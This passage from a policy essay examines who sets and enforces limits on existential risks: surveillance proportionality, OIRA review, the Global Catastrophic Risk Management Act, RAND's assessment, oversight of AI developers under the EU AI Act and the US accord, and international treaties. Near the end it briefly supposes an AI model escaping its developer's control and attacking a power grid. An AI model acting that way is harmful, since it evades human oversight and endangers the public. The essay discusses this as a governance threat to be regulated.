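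Licensing the suppliers easily passes the final step, because it prevents thousands of expected deaths and mostly just requires some paperwork from a small number of firms. Monitoring the participants is harder to judge. It might be acceptable if it covered only the dangerous equipment during working hours, since participants choose to be there and can leave, but it would be much harder to justify if it extended to their homes.

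Monitoring everyone would add only about one minute to the average person's expected life for each year under observation, beyond what the other safeguards achieve, which is too little to justify it. If the risk were 100 times higher at every stage, the gain would still be less than two hours. At 1,000 times higher, it would be nearly 18 hours, and some people might accept surveillance in exchange for that. The argument for universal surveillance is strong only in conditions close to those of Bostrom's hypothesis, where devastation is extremely likely without such surveillance.

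### Warrants, expiry dates and courts

A safeguard that passes the test can still be abused later, so the law should also limit how officials use it. If the government monitored the participants, it could encrypt the recordings and require a judge's warrant before anyone looked at them. Sanchez's example shows that a warrant requirement may not survive a change of government. Bostrom suggests adding a technical limit he calls "structured transparency", in which the system would work only if several independent bodies each gave permission, and officials would see only the information they needed. He leaves open how well this would work in practice. Not making the recordings at all would probably prevent abuse more reliably than any of these limits.

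An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider a restriction that people had grown used to. For instance, a law on monitoring participants might lapse after three years unless the legislature renewed it, and the agency would have to report what the monitoring had found. Automatic expiry is less suitable for controls on suppliers, because the material would be just as dangerous after three years and a careless delay in the legislature could leave it unprotected. These controls are cheap and burden few people, so a regular review would be better.

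Courts should be able to review the whole scheme as well as individual warrants. This is difficult when the danger is secret. In Bostrom's story about easily made bombs, the government could not explain why it had banned physics without telling people what to look for. A court could hear evidence about the danger in private, with a security-cleared lawyer arguing for the people affected. This protection is weaker than a public hearing, but much better than letting the agency judge its own case.

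### Licensing or halting advanced AI

Proposals to control advanced AI vary in how many people they would restrict. Russell would require developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. This would limit what companies may sell but would not require anyone to monitor the public. Amodei's call for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress would also mainly restrict developers, although a long delay would harm people who might have benefited from better medicines or other products. A ban on open-weight models would restrict far more people, because it would limit what anyone may run on their own computer.

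As long as only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, licensing those companies is similar to licensing the 20 suppliers. SB 53 currently applies to an estimated five to eight companies, so a regulator could inspect all of them without monitoring anyone else. Companies have interests in commercial freedom and trade secrets, but those interests are easier to outweigh than an individual's privacy at home.

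That advantage may not last. Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. After five years the same model would cost about $400,000, which thousands of organisations could afford. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments would then need increasingly harsh measures to keep control.

A permanent ban on models with that ability would therefore become more intrusive each year, even if its wording never changed. Legislators should repeat the proportionality test whenever enforcement spreads to a new group, such as small businesses or hobbyists. A temporary halt is easier to defend if governments use it to strengthen defences against expected dangers, so that they have less need to watch all those people when it ends.

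## Who sets the level of risk and enforces it

A proportionality test protects people only if an institution applies it. For most dangers to human survival, no US agency is responsible for deciding how much risk is too much, finding the activities that exceed that level and stopping them. Agencies that regulate food, workplaces and reactors use the powers Congress gave them, and Congress has given nobody general authority over extinction risks.

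### Dangers that agencies leave alone

White House review of regulation starts too late to fill this gap. An agency decides to write a rule, estimates its costs and benefits, and sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews major rules. OIRA may ask for changes, and a court may later strike the rule down. If the agency never proposes a rule, OIRA has nothing to review. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, Livermore (2022) argues that the lack of review when agencies don't act does more harm than any flaw in how economists value catastrophes, because agencies are much more likely to worsen a catastrophic risk by ignoring it than by writing a bad rule.

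The hypothetical safeguard would cost $20 billion and bring $72 billion a year in benefits if the calculation includes everyone alive. But no official has to do that calculation unless an agency has proposed the safeguard.

Courts don't correct the problem either. The law lets them compel an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed, but plaintiffs have to prove so much that Livermore calls the provision nearly a dead letter. People can also petition an agency for a new rule, but if it refuses, judges usually defer to its decision.

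Livermore doesn't measure how often agencies overlook worthwhile rules, but he gives good reasons to expect it with catastrophes. If he is right, reviewers need to do more than restrain agencies. Some economists have argued that agency heads always want larger budgets and wider powers. Livermore replies that their pay doesn't rise with their budgets, that expansion brings hostile hearings and lawsuits, and that some political appointees want to shrink the agencies they run.

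One reason is that responsibility is divided among many bodies or assigned to none. During the COVID-19 pandemic, different federal agencies handled monitoring, vaccines and supplies, while states and cities made many other decisions. For advanced AI and bioengineering, Livermore found it hard to identify any agency that would have to consider the danger.

Another reason is that most of the people at risk cannot vote in US elections, because they live abroad or have not been born. Livermore points out that a danger with a 1 in 1 million chance each year has about a 5 percent chance of occurring within 50,000 years, but hardly any chance before the next election. Psychology may add to the neglect, because people avoid thinking about horrors they feel unable to prevent. He concedes, though, that dread can also make them overestimate a risk.

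### A review that looks for neglected risks

Livermore's remedy, the Catastrophic Risk Review, would begin with a government-wide executive order. The administration would also ask Congress for more money, because OIRA is already overstretched. OIRA would then lead a group of officials from other agencies, and the public would have at least one chance to suggest risks and ways to reduce them.

The group would compare the costs and benefits of possible responses, such as rules, research grants and new statutes, and look for those with large net benefits. It would send its recommendations to whoever could act on them, such as an agency, Congress or a research funder. The initial review would deal with the backlog of neglected dangers, and a smaller permanent process would then keep the work up to date.

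Past examples show that OIRA can start work as well as check it. Under President George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to act, including one that urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fat. President Obama ordered agencies to re-examine their existing rules, and they found several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars. But the Food and Drug Administration already had authority over food labels. If no agency had authority over a danger, OIRA would have no agency to prompt, and the most useful result of the review might be a draft law.

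Livermore keeps cost-benefit analysis as the test because OIRA already uses it, and he worries that a review based on precaution would seem outside the office's role. The drawback is that the hypothetical safeguard fails the main analysis under the restored Circular A-4. Livermore considers better methods less urgent than better institutions, but in this case the institution would find the danger and then dismiss it because of the method it uses.

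Phillips-Robins would give agencies more of the work. Under his proposed principles, each agency would keep a register of the catastrophic and existential risks related to its work and look for chances to reduce them. It could not ignore a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary cut-off. The principles would not be binding, so he also drafted language for an executive order requiring each relevant agency to send OIRA a plan every year. The plan would give expert estimates of how likely and severe the risks are, explain the uncertainties, and propose action by the agency, the rest of the government or Congress.

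The plans would cover decisions that never pass through regulatory review, such as funding for research on dangerous pathogens and safety procedures for nuclear weapons. Making the plans public would also let Congress and journalists criticise them. But Phillips-Robins notes that agencies already have to hold planning meetings and send OIRA their priorities, and that these requirements seem to have become rote, with little effect on what agencies do. The plans he proposes could become just as rote unless OIRA had the staff to question them and the president cared about the answers.

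The White House appears to have adopted neither proposal. President Biden's April 2023 order on modernising regulatory review did not require catastrophic-risk plans, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress came closer in December 2022, three months after both essays appeared. It passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the yearly defence authorisation act, according to the U.S. Code. The Act defines existential risk narrowly, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An unrecoverable collapse therefore counts as a global catastrophe, like a severe pandemic from which people soon recover. The Act does not mention tyranny, although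 a severe enough one might fit the wording.

The U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) the task of coordinating an assessment, with senior officials from departments such as Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services. The Secretary must send Congress a report within a year of the Act and every ten years after that. The report has to include

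- expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
- separate estimates for the most worrying threats, where these are feasible and credible
- a list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years
- recommendations for laws that would support the evaluation and assessment of the risk

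The last item concerns laws that would help officials study the danger, but Congress did not ask in this report for laws that would reduce it.

The Act's other main duty is to prepare for the aftermath. Officials must add a strategy to federal emergency plans for meeting survivors' basic needs, test it in an exercise and report back to Congress. They have to assume that the disaster has disabled critical infrastructure and many state and local governments, and left the armed forces unable to give much help. These assumptions are sensible for a global catastrophe, but relief plans cannot reduce the harm from human extinction.

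The Act does not set a tolerated level of risk. Under the U.S. Code, it gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the required assessments and reports. If the assessment identified the invented activity as a serious danger, the Secretary could tell Congress but could not order the firm to install the safeguard.

The bill first introduced in the U.S. Congress put responsibility higher up, with the president, who would have submitted the assessment with help from a committee co-chaired by the president's representative. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*, this committee would also have reported on the government's plans for continuing to function in a disaster. The enacted text drops the committee. The change probably matters, because the president can tell other departments to change their priorities, while a cabinet secretary has little power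 to make them do so.

The ten-year interval between reports is hard to defend for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than a month before the Act became law, and the next report is not due until 2033.

### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the first assessment from RAND, a US research organisation. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, studied AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They found that overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mostly because of human activity. They expected the risk from supervolcanoes and from asteroids and comets to stay the same or fall.

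The quality of their evidence varies enormously between hazards.

| Hazard | What RAND could say about its likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | About once every 10 million years |
| Supervolcano eruption | About once every 15,000 years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1 percent |
| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates run from negligible to more than 80 percent |
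| Engineered pandemic | Little evidence |
| AI catastrophe | Deeply uncertain, with little evidence or rigorous modelling |

Congress had asked for expert estimates of the total risk, but Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities. They argue that a single scale would hide more than it revealed, because an eruption and an AI catastrophe arise in very different ways and the evidence about them is just as different. They asked the same questions about each hazard, including how it might unfold, what it would damage and where people could intervene. Because a society can collapse without most of its members dying, they looked at damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities as well as deaths.

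They also had high confidence that extinction would be permanent and that humanity could recover from lesser disasters, but low confidence in anyone's understanding of the step that matters most for survival, which is how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilisation or extinction.

This approach helps officials find useful precautions. Willis and colleagues list many, including deflecting asteroids, stockpiling food, and pausing AI development until safety protocols are in place. The approach is less useful for enforcing a limit because it gives officials no figure to compare with that limit. The five recommendations are to make risk assessment part of managing these dangers, fund more research, write plans where the evidence is good enough, cooperate with other countries, and adapt planning to uncertainty that nobody can remove. None specifies how much risk is acceptable or which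 agency should refuse permission for a dangerous activity.

Political attention has since moved towards shrinking FEMA. In May 2026, a council appointed by President Trump proposed a smaller agency that would leave more of disaster preparedness and recovery to the states, according to CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*. Many of the changes would need approval from Congress. The council was concerned with disasters such as floods and hurricanes. But the Act requires planners to assume that the states are largely unable to function, so a system that relies more on the states would be weaker in the kind of disaster the Act describes.

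### The British register

The United Kingdom is clearer about who must act. Its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, describes a reasonable worst case for each of dozens of emergencies. Each risk has a lead government department responsible for planning for it. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires local bodies such as councils, police forces and hospitals to assess local risks and prepare for them. The US Act requires the Secretary to consult a long list of officials but assigns none of them a particular hazard.

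The register does not score extinction separately. The highest of its five impact levels starts at just over 1,000 deaths, and its lowest likelihood band covers anything below 0.2 percent. For most accidents and natural hazards, that likelihood is measured over five years. The hypothetical activity has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing everyone in five years. It would get the same scores as an industrial accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,500 people, even though the expected number of deaths is 40,000 for the activity and 1.5 for the accident.

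That scale is reasonable for deciding how many ambulances and generators to keep ready, but it would be a poor guide to risks to human survival. The register is also a planning tool, so a department that leads on a risk may still have no power to stop a private firm from creating it. A government could fix the scoring fairly easily by adding further levels above 1,000 deaths and below 0.2 percent, but it would need legislation to give each lead department the power to restrict the source of the danger.

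### Who checks the AI developers

Developers of advanced AI have come under more new forms of supervision than any other source of existential risk, though few of these came from Congress. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 US experts considered 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds in early 2025. They had limited optimism about most of the measures and grew more sceptical with each round. The study concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The panel was small and met before the incidents of 2026, but Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by the start of October that year.

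Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers from 2028. An auditor can see records that the public cannot, and may notice that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But if auditors have to judge a company against its own safety framework, as in the California and New York laws, they can check only whether the company followed the framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. A developer whose framework allowed a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction could pass every year. If an auditor finds a serious danger, someone else also needs the power to halt the work before the next annual report.

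SB 813, one of two California bills that deal with who checks AI models, would in its 2025 form have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify models. Developers with a certificate would have been better protected in some lawsuits. The private organisations could hire specialists and update their standards faster than a legislature can, but developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Banks did much the same before the 2008 financial crisis, when they paid rating agencies to assess mortgage investments and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax organisation, but would need enough expertise to recognise one.

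The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow independence rules, and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It would not require developers to hire an auditor. On its own, it would do little to reduce the risk of extinction, but it would make audits under other laws more trustworthy.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

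For the firm in the invented case, a fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $15 billion, less than the $20 billion yearly cost of the safeguard. The firm would therefore probably worry more about losing the European market than about the fine. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so the Commission has little power over a model that a US company trains and uses only internally. If such a model escaped its developer's control, a recall in Europe would come too late.

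The United States instead has a voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He had said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

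An external auditor and a board committee could still help, because directors who have been warned in writing find it harder to claim ignorance later. But the directors owe duties to the company, and under the accord, the people who profit from taking the risk still decide how much of it to accept.

Some companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Evaluators present during training could see problems that a yearly audit would miss, including dangerous behaviour in models that never go on sale. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but they are government employees with a legal right of entry, and the Commission can order a reactor to shut down. An evaluator who depends on a company's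 invitation can advise it to stop, but the company can decline the advice or end the invitation.

| Arrangement | Who sets the acceptable level | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Not the auditor; probably the developer, through its framework | An independent auditor | Nobody, through the audit alone |
| California SB 813 (2025 form) | A private certifier approved by the attorney general | The certifier | Nobody directly; the certifier can withhold its certificate |
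| California AB 1405 (2025 form) | Nobody; it regulates auditors | An enrolled auditor, if another law or a contract calls for an audit | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | The developer proposes a level, and the Commission can challenge it | The Commission and experts it appoints | The Commission, within the EU market |
| White House accord | The developer | Its board committee and external auditor | The developer |
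| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The evaluators | The developer |

Under these arrangements, no legislature states the highest risk it will accept. The EU comes closest to having a public body set that limit, but the Commission would have to decide case by case whether a developer's own limit was too high.

The US government has some power to intervene. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an export control directive to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Officials can use export law to restrict who receives a technology abroad, and they can do so quickly, without waiting for Congress. But the law exists to protect national security and foreign policy. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be, and it is poorly suited to stopping dangerous training at home.

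Dividing these jobs among several bodies has advantages. A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk people should bear, but it cannot evaluate a model. An independent agency can employ specialists, demand evidence from developers and issue an order within hours. Courts can then check whether the agency had good grounds. A single body that did everything could quietly relax the limit whenever enforcement became awkward, as the Brookhaven reviewers nearly did when they judged their own bound comfortable.

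### One country's decision

Even a well-designed national regulator answers only to one country's voters. In the invented case, if the activity takes place in the United States, about 96 percent of the people it might kill live elsewhere. They have no vote on the limit and no right to see the evidence. If a government requires the safeguard, the firm may also move to a country that doesn't, and the stricter country would then lose the business without reducing the risk to the world.

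International law already addresses part of this by requiring states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out more detailed rules in 2001. They cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of lesser harm, so they would seem to fit the invented activity very well. The home state would have to authorise the activity in advance, have its risks assessed, and notify and consult the states likely to be harmed.

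These rules are weak when the states disagree. Under the Commission's text, the home state must take the others' interests into account but can still authorise the activity. The text sets no maximum probability of harm. Governments never turned it into a treaty, although courts treat some of its principles as binding custom. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Compensation, the usual remedy for harm, would be worthless after an extinction.

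Treaties on particular dangers are stronger but leave large gaps. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of their nuclear material, while the five nuclear powers it recognises have only promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and a laboratory studying a pathogen for defence can look much like one building a weapon.

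Some international commitments have recently ended or weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Mondaq's *Congressional Affairs Quarterly Update*. The US withdrew from the global climate treaty in January, according to the *Public Policy Report* (2026) of AIBS, an American association of biologists. International bodies still study the dangers. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), by the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, examines threats such as pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and nuclear winter, but neither body can order governments to act.

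The main AI treaty so far is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in 2024. Governments that join it agree to manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It sets no limit on extinction risk, and governments do not have to apply it to their national security activities.

Advocates of a stronger treaty want limits that inspectors could verify. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears human extinction from AI, published a draft agreement that would restrict the size of training runs and track the specialised chips they require. The United States and China would lead it. General international law lacks a common limit, a right of inspection and a way to respond to violations, and such a treaty would add all three. It would also weaken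 the excuse that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway.

Inspecting chips is promising because large data centres are hard to hide and few companies can make the most advanced chips. But the limit on computation would have to fall as developers learned to do more with less, and governments would have to agree to each reduction. States might also leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. A state that left an AI treaty might need much less time to train a prohibited model if it already had the chips, so inspectors would have to control the chips as well as count them.

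Governments are still far from such an agreement. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

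Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding. If an AI system escaped its developer and attacked a Chinese power grid, the US government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack and share what it knew about stopping it. That would lower the risk of war even if the two countries had not agreed on how safe AI must be. But the government can share only what it has been told, and California and New York might not require a company to report a loss of control until somebody is hurt.
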